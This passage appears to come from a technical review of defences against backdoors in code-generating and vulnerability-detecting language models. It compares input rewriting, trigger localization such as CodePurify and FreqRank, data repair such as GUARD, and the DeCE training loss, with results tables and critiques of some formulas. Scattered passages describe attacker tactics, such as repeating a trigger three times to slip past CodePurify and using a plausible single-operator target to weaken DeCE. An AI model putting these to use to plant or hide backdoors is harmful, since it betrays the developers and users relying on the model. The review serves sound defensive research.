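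*Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, a master's thesis (Gonçalves, 2025), tested replacing every function and variable name with a generic placeholder before the code reaches the model. This was meant to stop attackers from misleading an unpoisoned model with carefully chosen names, so the thesis doesn't measure protection against backdoors, but a backdoor defence might use the same rewrite.

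The model was a 1.23-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that had already been trained to detect vulnerabilities in code with all names replaced. Gonçalves trained it further on functions altered in several ways, with about half of the variable names replaced. On the altered test functions, its F1 score and accuracy were both 65% without the renaming step, and 63% and 64% with it. The test set held only about 1,000 functions, so differences this small could be chance.

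The result suggests that wholesale renaming can have little effect on the performance of a model trained on renamed code. Gonçalves made the comparison on altered code, though, so it doesn't directly measure the effect on clean inputs. Gonçalves also warns that renaming can degrade performance significantly if the model has never trained on renamed code.

A developer who trains the model can rename everything in the training data too, which removes any trigger that consists of a name before the model can learn it. Someone who has downloaded a finished model would have to train it further on renamed code. Renaming also does little against triggers made of unused code, because it turns `int capacity = 5333;` into something like `int var1 = 5333;` and leaves the statement and the number in place.

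### The general trade-off, and a way round it for images

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) examined defences that process inputs before they reach a backdoored image classifier. One of these defences, ShrinkPad, shrinks a picture and fills the border. Another, BDMAE, hides parts of the picture and uses a second neural network to reconstruct them. Increasing the amount of shrinking or hiding lowered both the attack success rate (ASR) and the accuracy on clean pictures.

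Milder settings can work, but only against some triggers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, BDMAE lowered the ASR of a visible patch from 100% to 3% and reduced accuracy by less than two points. Against a pattern blended faintly over the whole picture, the ASR was still 85%. ShrinkPad lowered the ASR of the blended pattern to 6%, but reduced accuracy by seven points. Neither had any effect when the trigger was a rotation of the picture.

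Their theoretical argument starts from how far a rewrite moves the model's internal representation of an input. Let $F(x)$ be the model's predicted probabilities for an input $x$, $\tilde{x}$ the rewritten input and $K$ the number of classes. Let $\mu$ and $\tilde{\mu}$ be the distributions of the model's internal features before and after rewriting. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x) - F(\tilde{x})\rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\; W_1(\mu,\tilde{\mu}),$$

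where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that the features would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other, and $\alpha$ depends on the probability densities of the rewritten inputs.

The inequality means that a rewrite that barely moves the features can barely change the predictions. A defence that keeps the features nearly fixed to protect clean accuracy therefore also limits how much it can weaken the backdoor, because predictions on triggered inputs stay close to the ones the attacker chose.

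The theorem does not prove that prevention must reduce accuracy. It gives only an upper limit, so a large movement of the features may not change a prediction. It also applies to clean and triggered inputs separately, so a defence could move triggered inputs a long way and clean inputs hardly at all. The trade-off requires the extra assumption that the defence cannot distinguish the two. Chen, Shao and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They argue that defences of this type lack information about the backdoor, so they alter all features indiscriminately, including those that clean accuracy depends on.

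REFINE avoids the conflict by changing what the model's outputs mean. The defender leaves the backdoored model unchanged and shuffles the class labels, so the output for "cat" might now stand for "dog". A second network then learns to transform pictures so that the model gives the right answer under the new labels. It has to turn a picture of a dog into something the model classifies as a cat, which requires drastic changes that tend to destroy the trigger as well. Training needs only unlabelled clean pictures, because the original model's predictions supply the labels.

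On CIFAR-10, REFINE lowered the ASR of seven attacks to below 2% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.8 to 3 points. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the ASR stayed below 3%. Clean accuracy rose slightly for three attacks and fell for the other four, by up to 4.5 points.

A further experiment supports their account of the trade-off. They trained the same transforming network without shuffling the labels. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but the attack success rate remained between 63% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks. Without shuffled labels, the network is trained only to preserve the old predictions, which it can do while leaving the trigger largely intact.

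The low ASR may be misleading. If a trigger survived the transformation, the model would still give the attacker's original output, but the shuffled labels would map it to another class. The prediction would then be wrong even though the ASR was zero. The main results report only clean accuracy and ASR, which cannot distinguish this outcome from a correct prediction.

REFINE was tested only on images, and transferring it to code would make that ambiguity worse. With two labels, the only possible shuffle swaps them. If the trigger survived, the attacker's "safe" would become "vulnerable", which is the correct label for every vulnerable function, so the defence would appear to have worked. For models that generate code, there is no short list of labels to shuffle. The transforming network also adjusts pixels continuously, which has no direct equivalent for tokens.

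### Rewording a request

When a model writes code from a description, a defence can instead use a language model to paraphrase the description. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase each Lyra description into a "safe prompt". For CodeT5 with a single "bb" as the trigger, this lowered the ASR from 97% to 10%, but it also lowered clean BLEU from 75 to 43. They attributed the loss to changes in meaning and to wording that the model hadn't been trained on.

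In one of their own examples, the description asks the program to query a table called `usuarios` using variables called `$usuario$` and `$password$`. The correct code has to repeat those names exactly, so a paraphrase that tidies or translates them leads the model to write a different program.

Yang, Hu and colleagues used the stronger GPT-5 in their study of Verilog. They compared their own method, semantic consensus decoding, with paraphrasing, translation into Chinese and back, and two versions of ONION, one that deletes one word and one that deletes five. The attacks' triggers were the meaningless token "cf" used three times, the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security". Three models, three attacks and two benchmarks gave 18 settings.

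| Defence | Average ASR, VerilogEval | Average ASR, ResBench | Settings with zero ASR | Designs passing tests, VerilogEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 93% | 0 of 18 | 43.9% |
| ONION, one word | 81% | 56% | 0 | 40.8% |
| ONION, five words | 60% | 12% | 3 | 38.0% |
| Back-translation | 69% | 48% | 0 | 45.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 13% | 1 | 41.8% |
| Semantic consensus decoding | 2% | 1% | 11 | 43.6% |

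(The paper's text credits paraphrasing with two zeros, but its detailed results contain only one.)

The last column averages DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder and leaves out the third model, CodeLlama. CodeLlama's pass rate is 44% with consensus decoding and 36% undefended, but the gain may come from testing on a different selection of tasks. The percentages behind the 44% don't correspond to whole numbers of the benchmark's 156 tasks, but they do fit sets of 132 and 84 tasks.

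Back-translation did not harm the designs, but it left most attacks working. ONION with five deletions was much more effective on ResBench, where requests are shorter. A longer request contains more legitimate words that ONION could delete instead of the trigger.

Paraphrasing did well against "cf" and the added sentence but poorly against "security", where the ASR ranged from 14% to 61%. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a request, and "security" is part of that meaning. GPT-5 may replace "security" with "secure" or "safe", and the attack still succeeds if the backdoor also responds to the new word. Qwen2.5-Coder was especially sensitive to such variants. The instruction to assume that the request was unsafe and turn it into a "safe prompt" may have made matters worse, because it could easily lead GPT-5 to introduce a synonym of the trigger.

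### Keeping the original request as well

Semantic consensus decoding avoids some of these problems because it never relies on the rewritten request alone. Let $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ be the main model's lists of scores for every possible next token, given the full request and the version reduced to its functional requirements. The system combines them as

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i}-\ell_{\text{key},i})^2},$$

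where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\beta$ sets the strength of the defence, 1.5 by default. If the lists nearly agree, with $D = 0.05$, the full request keeps 93% of its influence. If they differ sharply, with $D = 2$, it keeps 5%.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an attacker can shift the scores. If a trigger shifts them by $\Delta$, the shift that remains after correction is $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$. Because a stronger trigger also causes a stronger correction, this never exceeds $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25 at the default setting.

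The derivation assumes that $D$ is about as large as $\Delta$, which may not be true. $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary, so a large change to one token's score barely increases it. With 32,000 tokens, raising one token's score by 10 gives a $D$ of 0.06, and 92% of the change survives. The low ASRs suggest that the tested backdoors shift many scores at once, but the formula doesn't guarantee that every backdoor will.

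An experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder shows how much depends on the quality of the rewrite. Yang, Hu and colleagues replaced the reduced request with a cruder rewrite that kept only the module header, which lists a circuit's name, inputs and outputs. This removes any trigger in the user's wording, but also most of the user's instructions.

| $\beta$ | ASR, reduced request | Designs passing, reduced request | ASR, header only | Designs passing, header only |
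|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 92.1% | 45.9% | 92.1% | 45.9% |
| 0.5 | 79.9% | 44.9% | 54.9% | 34.6% |
| 1.0 | 19.9% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 22.9% |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 44.7% | 0% | 17.1% |

When the model receives only the header, each gain in security comes with a large loss of working designs. An adder and a multiplier can have identical inputs and outputs, so the header often doesn't show which one the user wants. With the reduced request, the attack success rate falls almost as far as with the header alone, and the pass rate drops by just over one percentage point.

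All of these pass rates come from requests that contain a trigger, and the paper gives no matching figures for defended models on clean requests. The harm there is probably small, because the system still produces about as many working designs on triggered requests, where it relies heavily on the reduced version, and it should stay closer to the original on clean requests.

The risk for clean requests comes from the small model that reduces them. Two Verilog engineers checked 100 of its reductions and rated 80% complete, 17% partly complete and 3% failures that lost important requirements. A lost requirement makes the two lists of scores diverge, just as a trigger does, so the system gives less weight to the full request even though only the full request is right at that point.

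## Can the trigger be located and replaced while the rest of the code is left alone?

The trigger can largely be located and replaced, at least in the attacks researchers have tried. CodePurify, Mu and colleagues' method, looks for the one name or statement that acts as the trigger and replaces only that. It stopped most attacks and lowered clean scores by less than 1.5 points on average. However, the drop is small mainly because a detection step leaves most clean inputs untouched, so the method depends heavily on how good that detector is.

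### How CodePurify finds the trigger

A trigger controls the model's output, so hiding it should change the model's confidence far more than hiding any other part of the function. CodePurify looks for this pattern.

1. It makes a separate copy of the input for each identifier and each statement, with that one element masked.
2. The model processes every copy. CodePurify records how far the model's confidence in its original output falls each time.
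3. It converts these changes into a probability distribution over the elements.
4. It computes the entropy of the distribution, which is low when one element accounts for most of the total and high when all elements count about equally.
5. If the entropy is low, CodePurify treats the input as poisoned and the element with the largest change as the trigger. A masked language model, which predicts missing code from the code on both sides, fills the gap with something harmless.

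The model then processes the repaired input. If CodePurify judges an input clean, the model receives it unaltered.

For an input $x$ with $n$ elements, let $\hat y$ be the model's original output and $x_{\setminus i}$ the input with element $i$ masked. The calculation is

$$s_i = P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus i}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i,$$

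and the input counts as poisoned if $H$ is below a cut-off $t$.

In the QEMU function, masking a whole statement hides all of `int capacity = 5333;` at once, which ONION can't do. The model's confidence in "safe" should then drop sharply, while masking most other lines should barely affect it. A simple replacement is enough here, since the line never runs.

Each mask requires another run of the model, so the method takes longer on functions with more elements. For program repair, the average time per function rose from 0.34 to 0.82 seconds.

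### The published cut-off does not fit the formula

Mu and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 0.1 for defenders who have no clean data to tune it on. With the formula above, that cut-off would never flag a realistic function.

In a function with 20 elements and the clearest possible trigger, masking the trigger changes the confidence by 1, and masking anything else changes it by 0. The trigger gets a probability of $e/(e+19)$, or about 0.125, and each of the other elements gets about 0.046. The entropy is 2.95, close to the $\ln 20$, or 3.00, it would be if no element mattered. The two values are close because changes in confidence can't exceed 1, and the exponential step turns them into fairly similar numbers. Even a function with two elements can't have an entropy below 0.36.

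The entropy also depends more on the length of the function than on whether it contains a trigger:

| Elements in the function | Entropy with one decisive element | Entropy with no decisive element |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 4.61 |

A cut-off high enough to catch the trigger in a 20-element function would flag every 10-element function, poisoned or not.

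The reported experiments probably used some quantity other than the printed formula. In the main tests, Mu and colleagues computed the entropy of clean examples and set the cut-off by the percentage of them they wanted to leave unaltered, instead of using the default cut-off. That procedure works with any score that separates clean inputs from poisoned ones, but with the printed formula it would mostly pick out short functions. It is hard to see how such a rule could have stopped four fifths of the attacks on clone detection.

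Their results for different cut-offs suggest the same thing. If low entropy signals a trigger, a cut-off of zero flags nothing, and raising it can only make the program alter more clean functions. Yet they report that clean accuracy rose sharply as the cut-off went from 0 to 0.1 and more slowly after that. This would make sense if the program flagged inputs *above* the cut-off. They have not revised the paper since October 2024 and seem not to have released code that would settle the matter. Chen and colleagues did run CodePurify in their own study, so a usable version of the rule exists.

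One simple alternative would be to divide each confidence change by the sum of all the changes, without the exponential. The entropy in the 20-element example would then be zero, and 0.1 would be a plausible cut-off for a rule that flags low entropy. This would still not explain why raising the cut-off improved clean accuracy. Longer functions would also remain a problem, because small changes from harmless elements add up. Suppose that masking the trigger changes the confidence by 1 and masking any other element changes it by 0.0005. The entropy is 0.08 with 20 elements but 0.41 with 100, so the rule would miss the same trigger in the longer function. A defender could avoid this by setting different cut-offs for different lengths.

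Another option is to look only at the highest score. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this with UNMASK, a method for models that fill in many missing tokens at once. UNMASK scores each input token by how strongly masking it affects the predicted output, adjusted for how closely the token and the output are associated. If the highest score passes a cut-off, UNMASK flags the input and treats that token as the suspected trigger. Harmless tokens can't dilute the highest score, but a longer input is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by chance. The method relies on predicting tokens at any position in parallel, which ordinary left-to-right models can't do directly.

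### Results against planted triggers

The table gives CodePurify's results in the 48 scenarios that Mu and colleagues also used to test ONION. Without a defence, the ASR averaged at least 99% in every row. "Clean loss" is the average fall in accuracy or, for repair, in BLEU.

| Task | Model | Clean loss (points) | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR | Average ASR of the next best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
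| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 0.23 | 44.24% | 27% to 58% | 64% |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 0.98 | 4.32% | 1% to 11% | 64% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 0.31 | 17.98% | 12% to 24% | 57% |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 1.49 | 16.86% | 12% to 20% | 57% |
| Program repair | CodeBERT | 0.15 | 2.39% | 0.5% to 6% | 15% |
| Program repair | CodeT5 | 0.14 | 2.56% | 0.7% to 6% | 15% |

The repair results are the most convincing, because an unpoisoned repair model almost never writes the attacker's code by accident. But CodePurify's lead over the next best defence on repair comes almost entirely from one of the eight settings. That defence, activation clustering, groups training examples by their internal representations, removes a suspicious group and retrains the model. It failed almost completely when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data with unused code that varied from example to example.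 In the other seven settings, its ASR averaged just under 3%, about the same as CodePurify's.

Some runs also lost more accuracy on clean code than the averages suggest. In one defect-detection run with CodeT5, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.7%. That 3.5-point drop is more than two fifths of the model's original advantage over always answering "safe".

CodeBERT's 44% on defect detection is below the floor of 51% to 63% that Lee and colleagues measured, but *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) reports a corresponding figure of 30.82%. By that estimate, about a fifth of the backdoor's effect would survive CodePurify.

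### Why 4.32% is suspiciously low

CodeT5's 4.32% is far below either estimate, so, as with EliBadCode, the defence may be flipping the model's answers without restoring its ability to judge the code. With CodePurify running, the model misclassified about 1,105 of the 2,732 clean test functions, so it is unlikely to recognise 96% of vulnerable functions from the code itself.

The gap may arise because CodePurify replaces whichever element most supports the model's current answer. On a triggered function that answer is "safe", so the replacement removes the strongest support for "safe" and, with only two labels, can only change the prediction to "vulnerable". This could happen even when the element was not the trigger. The same bias should affect CodeBERT, whose lowest result of 27% is also below both estimates, but it seems much weaker there, and nothing in the experiment explains why.

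### Results against triggers that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues tested CodePurify on natural backdoors, the trigger-like patterns in models trained on clean data. The triggers were identifier names found by searching the trained models. On defect detection, CodePurify lowered the ASR from 37.7% to 15.4% for CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 29.1% for UniXcoder. CodeT5's ASR was already low and fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2, 2.4 and 1.8 points respectively.

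Chen and colleagues count only answers that the trigger changed, so these percentages need little correction for ordinary mistakes. Roughly two fifths of the effect therefore survived in CodeBERT and UniXcoder. In models that summarize code, CodePurify nearly halved CodeT5's ASR, from 16.0% to 8.4%, but UniXcoder's rose slightly, from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that natural triggers are harder to find because they lack distinct anomalies. Many of the names contain words that really are associated with one answer in the training data. The influence of a natural trigger may blend with that of legitimate names, whereas a planted trigger such as `capacity = 5333` stands apart from the rest of the function. Natural triggers are an unusually hard test for a method designed against planted ones, but the test shows that locating a trigger becomes less reliable when its influence is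 weaker.

### What happens without the detector

Mu and colleagues tested CodePurify without the entropy check, so that it rewrote every input. Although it replaced only the most suspicious element in each, CodeT5's BLEU score on program repair fell to about 57, practically the same as with ONION.

CodePurify's choice of element is precise only if the code contains a trigger. In a clean function, the most suspicious element is likely to be something important, such as the name of the main variable. If CodePurify replaces that name, a repair model that copies the new name into its answer will be wrong wherever it appears.

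Rewriting every input stopped only slightly more attacks than the full method, which gives a rough idea of how many triggers the detector catches. If an attack always works without a defence, the ASR formula for selective rewriting can be rearranged to

$$r = \frac{1 - \text{ASR}}{1 - S_T},$$

where $r$ is the detector's recall and $S_T$ is the ASR when every input goes through the rewriter. Suppose that the full method leaves an ASR of 18%, as for CodeBERT on clone detection, and that replacing an element in every input would lower it to 16%. Recall would then be about 98%. The 16% is hypothetical, but any small improvement implies high recall. Most of the attacks that still succeeded would then be ordinary model errors, or cases where CodePurify recognised a poisoned input but chose the wrong element or a poor replacement.

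The version that masks only statements was nearly useless against renamed identifiers. Mu and colleagues recommend this version and the names-only version only to defenders who already know what kind of attack to expect.

Any defence that repairs only flagged inputs inherits its detector's errors. An attacker who knows the method can make CodePurify miss a trigger by inserting it three times. If one copy is enough to activate the backdoor, the backdoor stays active when any single copy is masked, so CodePurify does not flag the input.

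### Looking for what stays the same

FreqRank, a search method described in *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025), would be less vulnerable to that trick. It changes an input's surroundings and looks for parts of the output that persist. It is meant for models that generate text or code and needs only their outputs, whereas CodePurify needs the model's confidence.

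FreqRank inserts ten different snippets into an input, one at a time, and collects the ten outputs. It finds the strings that these outputs share, keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how often they occur. Borana and colleagues tested it on CodeLlama and CodeGemma, which they backdoored through poisoned training data, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they backdoored through hidden instructions. In most of the experiments, the trigger `###peramaull` made the model include a fixed malicious string, which for code-writing tasks was a line that divides by zero. FreqRank ranked the malicious string in its top five in about 98% of cases, and in 81% when it inserted only three snippets.

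Once a developer has picked out the malicious string, FreqRank gathers all the inputs that produced it and ranks the strings they share, which should reveal the trigger. Four inputs were enough even when two were clean and had produced the string for some other reason. A fully automatic version assumes the top-ranked output string is malicious, inserts the suspected trigger into new inputs and checks whether that output string reappears. If the first three candidates all fail this check, it concludes that the model is not poisoned.

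The 98% comes from inputs that contained the trigger, so it measures how well FreqRank locates malicious output, not how often it would raise a false alarm on clean code. The method also relies on the attacker's output containing a fixed string, so it can't work when the output is just the label "safe", and it would be less reliable if the attacker varied the malicious code. FreqRank doesn't supply a corrected answer, so a developer who deletes the malicious line still has to check that the remaining code is right.

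### Repairing the training data instead

*GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) flags and repairs poisoned examples before training. In its setup, a small model called COTTON writes reasoning steps for a programming problem, and a second model follows them to write the code. The attack it defends against, SABER, marks words in the problem with Markdown's bold-text asterisks. In the poisoned examples, the reasoning contains a subtly wrong operator, which makes the resulting code wrong too.

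GUARD first uses the language model DeepSeek-R1 to check whether the reasoning in each training example solves the problem and whether anything in it looks like a trigger. GPT-3.5 then writes new reasoning for each flagged example, guided by the three most similar problems among the unflagged examples. COTTON then trains on the repaired dataset of about 9,000 examples.

| Test set | Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, GUARD | BLEU, no defence | BLEU, GUARD |
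|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-CoT | 4% | 52% | 19% | 45.6 | 44.4 |
| HumanEval-CoT | 6% | 81% | 19% | 46.3 | 44.4 |
| OpenEval-CoT | 4% | 59% | 18% | 46.8 | 45.7 |
| OpenEval-CoT | 6% | 73% | 36% | 49.1 | 46.0 |

BLEU here measures how closely COTTON's reasoning matches reference reasoning, and GUARD reduced it by one to three points. In the first row, paraphrasing every request reached the same 19% ASR as GUARD but lowered BLEU to 37.1, which is another reason to repair only what looks suspicious. An unpoisoned COTTON has an ASR of zero, so any ASR that remains after GUARD comes from the backdoor, which kept between about a quarter and a half of its effect.

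These numbers are less reliable than they look. The test sets have 164 and 178 problems, but every ASR Jin and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/21 or 1/22, which suggests that they measured it on only 21 and 22 problems. On OpenEval-CoT at 6% poisoning, GUARD would then beat the training-data filter BKI by only one problem, with eight successful attacks instead of nine.

The same goes for the quality of the final code. Four code models, on two test sets each, solved at least as many problems with GUARD's reasoning as with the poisoned reasoning. The largest gain was two problems. In one case, a model solved more problems with the poisoned reasoning than with reasoning from an unpoisoned COTTON, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

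False alarms probably do less harm in GUARD than in CodePurify. If the judge wrongly flags an example, GPT-3.5 replaces good reasoning with new reasoning that is usually also good and similar in style, because the same model helped create the original dataset. Repairing an example may also be better than deleting it, because GUARD writes new reasoning for the original problem. If the asterisks remain, COTTON is trained on the trigger paired with correct reasoning, which should weaken the link the attacker wanted.

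Missed examples do more harm. They stay in the training data and join the supposedly safe examples that GPT-3.5 uses as a guide, so some repairs may copy the attacker's errors. Jin and colleagues give no recall or false-alarm rate for the judge, so it is unclear whether the surviving attacks come from missed examples or faulty repairs.

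## Can a backdoor be kept out of a model, or removed from it, without loss of accuracy?

In most of the attacks that researchers have tried on code models, a backdoor can be kept out or removed with little loss of accuracy. Changing how a model trains, or repairing it afterwards, has often cut attack success rates from above 90% to a few per cent while lowering clean performance by about one or two points. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that prevention has to reduce accuracy. Both approaches also avoid the main problem with rewriting inputs, because the finished model receives every input unaltered.

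Two large reservations are that nobody has tested the best training method against an attacker who designs an attack to evade it, and that the best repair method has to find the trigger before it can remove the trigger's effect.

### Main patterns first, the trigger later

Yang and colleagues based their modified loss function, DeCE, on a pattern called early learning, in which a model trained on poisoned data first learns the patterns that most examples share and only later links the trigger to the target output. They observed this by measuring BLEU and ASR on held-out data after every epoch (one full pass through the training data). On Lyra, with "bb" inserted three times, the ASR reached nearly 90% by the third of 20 epochs, while BLEU on clean inputs showed no matching change.

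A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop training to avoid the jump in attack success rate, because they can't measure that rate and BLEU doesn't indicate when the jump is coming. Three epochs may also be too few for the model to learn its task.

Yang and colleagues attribute the jump to cross-entropy, the usual loss function. If a model gives probability $p$ to the next token in the training data, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient contains the factor $1/p$, which is about 1.1 for a well-fitted token with $p = 0.9$ and 100 for a badly fitted one with $p = 0.01$. The model fits poisoned examples badly at first because an infinite loop is an unlikely bug fix, so cross-entropy gives them a large influence on training.

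The factor of 100 exaggerates the difference. A model computes a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities, which shrinks the gradient when $p$ is small. The gradient with respect to the recorded token's raw score has size $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. It is still ten times as large for the badly fitted token as for the well-fitted one, so the argument holds in a weaker form.

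### How DeCE limits the pull

DeCE, short for Deceptive Cross-Entropy, computes the loss from altered probabilities and altered labels:

$$\ell_{\text{DeCE}} = -\sum_{i} y'_{i}\log p'_{i}, \qquad p' = \alpha^{e}p + (1-\alpha^{e})\,y', \qquad y' = (1-\epsilon)\,y + \frac{\epsilon}{V}.$$

The first formula gives the loss for one token of the answer, and training averages this loss over all the answer's tokens. The sum runs over the vocabulary, which has $V$ tokens, and $e$ is the epoch. The middle formula blends the model's probabilities with the recorded answer. This makes a badly fitted answer look better fitted than it is, so learning it lowers the loss by less. The danger of learning the trigger grows with each epoch, and the blending also grows stronger because $\alpha$ is slightly below 1.

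The last formula is label smoothing, which spreads a small share $\epsilon$ of the label's weight over the whole vocabulary. Yang and colleagues added it to stop gradients from vanishing. When they set $\epsilon$ to zero, BLEU fell to zero.

Ignoring label smoothing, the gradient factor changes from $1/p$ to

$$\frac{\alpha^{e}}{\alpha^{e}p + 1-\alpha^{e}}.$$

For a poisoned label with $p = 0.01$ and the default $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is about 50 at epoch 1 and 8.6 at epoch 10, compared with 100 under cross-entropy. The pull on the raw score shows which examples lose influence:

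| Probability of the recorded token | Cross-entropy | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

DeCE barely affects learning from answers the model has half learned, but it almost stops learning from answers to which the model gives almost no probability. This may be why it works on Bugs2Fix, where Yang and colleagues trained for only two epochs. The blending is still weak after two epochs, but it is enough to suppress a malicious token that starts with a probability of one in a million.

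The same table suggests how accuracy could fall. The training loss depends only on the probability of the recorded answer, so it also suppresses correct answers that have very low probability.

### DeCE compared with other training methods

Yang and colleagues trained five models of 125 to 350 million parameters on Lyra, Pisces and Bugs2Fix, with three kinds of trigger for each dataset. They compared DeCE with the BKI data filter, moderate-fitting and two other loss functions. These were in-trust loss, which adjusts how much training relies on each recorded label, and generalised cross-entropy (GCE), which reduces the influence of labels that may be wrong.

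The figures below are averages across the three datasets. The trigger was a single "bb" in Lyra and Pisces, with 5% of examples poisoned, and a function name in Bugs2Fix, with 1% poisoned.

| Training | CodeBERT BLEU | CodeBERT ASR | CodeT5 BLEU | CodeT5 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, cross-entropy | 62.14 | – | 70.10 | – |
| Poisoned data, cross-entropy | 60.65 | 48.40% | 69.87 | 97.80% |
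| BKI | 57.73 | 71.84% | 70.18 | 92.33% |
| In-trust loss | 50.36 | 34.19% | 70.19 | 99.01% |
| Moderate-fitting | 39.47 | 7.59% | 67.78 | 0.06% |
| GCE | 59.88 | 0.20% | 63.60 | 0.00% |
| DeCE | 60.15 | 0.00% | 68.72 | 0.00% |

Moderate-fitting shows the expected trade-off between preventing backdoors and preserving accuracy. On CodeBERT, it removed most of the backdoor but lowered the BLEU score by a third. CodeT5 lost only two BLEU points, perhaps because it had already received more of the training needed to write code and could learn the task before the trigger.

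GCE came close to DeCE in some settings and failed in others. On Lyra, it lowered CodeT5's BLEU from 75 to 57, and on Bugs2Fix, it left CodeT5's ASR at 91% when the trigger was unused code. DeCE was more consistent, with an ASR of zero in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, and 0.05% in the other two. Ordinary errors don't add to the ASR in code generation, so these zeros mean that the backdoor is gone.

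The accuracy loss from DeCE depends on the baseline. Compared with the poisoned models, DeCE lowered average BLEU by half a point on CodeBERT and just over one point on CodeT5. Compared with models trained on clean data, the losses were 2.0 and 1.4 points. GraphCodeBERT had the largest loss against the clean baseline, at four points, but poisoning alone had already lowered its score by more than four. Some individual results were worse than the averages. On Lyra, CodeT5 lost three points of BLEU and more than six of CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares the structure of the code.

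Yang and colleagues trained with DeCE only on poisoned data, so they did not compare it with cross-entropy on clean data. That comparison would be useful because most developers' data contains no backdoor, and it would show any accuracy they would lose by using DeCE.

### Larger models and working code

DeCE worked even better on Lyra with three models of six to seven billion parameters. Without a defence, ASR was between 90% and 99.5%. DeCE reduced it to zero in all nine runs and never lowered BLEU by more than 0.9 points.

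Yang and colleagues also trained three models on CodeHarmony, a larger dataset of 15,800 examples, and ran the resulting code against test cases. This is stronger evidence than BLEU, since it shows whether the programs work. The trigger was "bb" used three times. These are the results on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems:

| Model | Problems solved, clean training | Solved, poisoned | Solved, DeCE | ASR, poisoned | ASR, DeCE |
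|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 75.6% | 1.2% |
| CodeGen (350 million) | 18.9% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| CodeLlama (7 billion) | 32.9% | 26.8% | 31.7% | 63.4% | 1.2% |

On two further test sets the pattern was similar, and DeCE never fell more than 1.3 points below clean training. (The paper gives the poisoning rate for this experiment variously as 1%, 5% and 10%.)

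The classification results are harder to interpret. On code smell detection, which looks for signs of poor design, CodeBERT trained with DeCE kept its 85% accuracy, while the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to exactly zero. A model that misclassifies about 15% of ordinary inputs should sometimes give the target label by mistake. The rate may be zero because Yang and colleagues counted only answers that the trigger changed, or because the trigger now pushes the model away from the target label.

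### Choosing the settings, and attackers who know them

Yang and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.985 and 0.995 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 or 0.1. On Lyra, a higher $\alpha$ raised both BLEU and ASR, while too large an $\epsilon$ lowered both. A defender can measure BLEU but not the attacker's ASR, and so may be tempted to raise $\alpha$ too far. The defender could plant a known trigger in a copy of the data and measure its ASR, though an attacker's trigger might behave differently. The right $\alpha$ also depends on the number of epochs, since the formula uses $\alpha^e$.

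The DeCE paper discusses attackers who know about DeCE but reports no experiment with one. According to the paper, such an attacker would poison more of the data so that the model learns the trigger early, but somebody might notice the extra examples.

A less conspicuous option would be a more plausible target output. Suppose the malicious patch differs from the correct one by a single operator, and the model gives the wrong operator a probability of 0.1 from the start. DeCE then leaves about nine tenths of the usual gradient toward that operator in the first epoch and half in the tenth. DeCE might also be weak on defect detection, because models are unsure about many functions in Devign and so rarely give "safe" a near-zero probability for a vulnerable one. Yang and colleagues did not test DeCE on that task.

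In image classification, the share of data the attacker poisons affects whether a model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger. When 10% of the images were poisoned, the model fitted them faster than the clean ones, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found in code. At 1%, that difference disappeared. DeCE's blending is weakest in the first epochs, so a trigger that the model learns immediately would be a hard test for it.

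Zhao and Wressnegger also found that it can be hard to defend against many kinds of trigger without losing accuracy. The four earlier training methods they tested on CIFAR-10 each kept average accuracy at 88% to 91%, but the most effective of seven attacks against each method still had a success rate of at least 56%.

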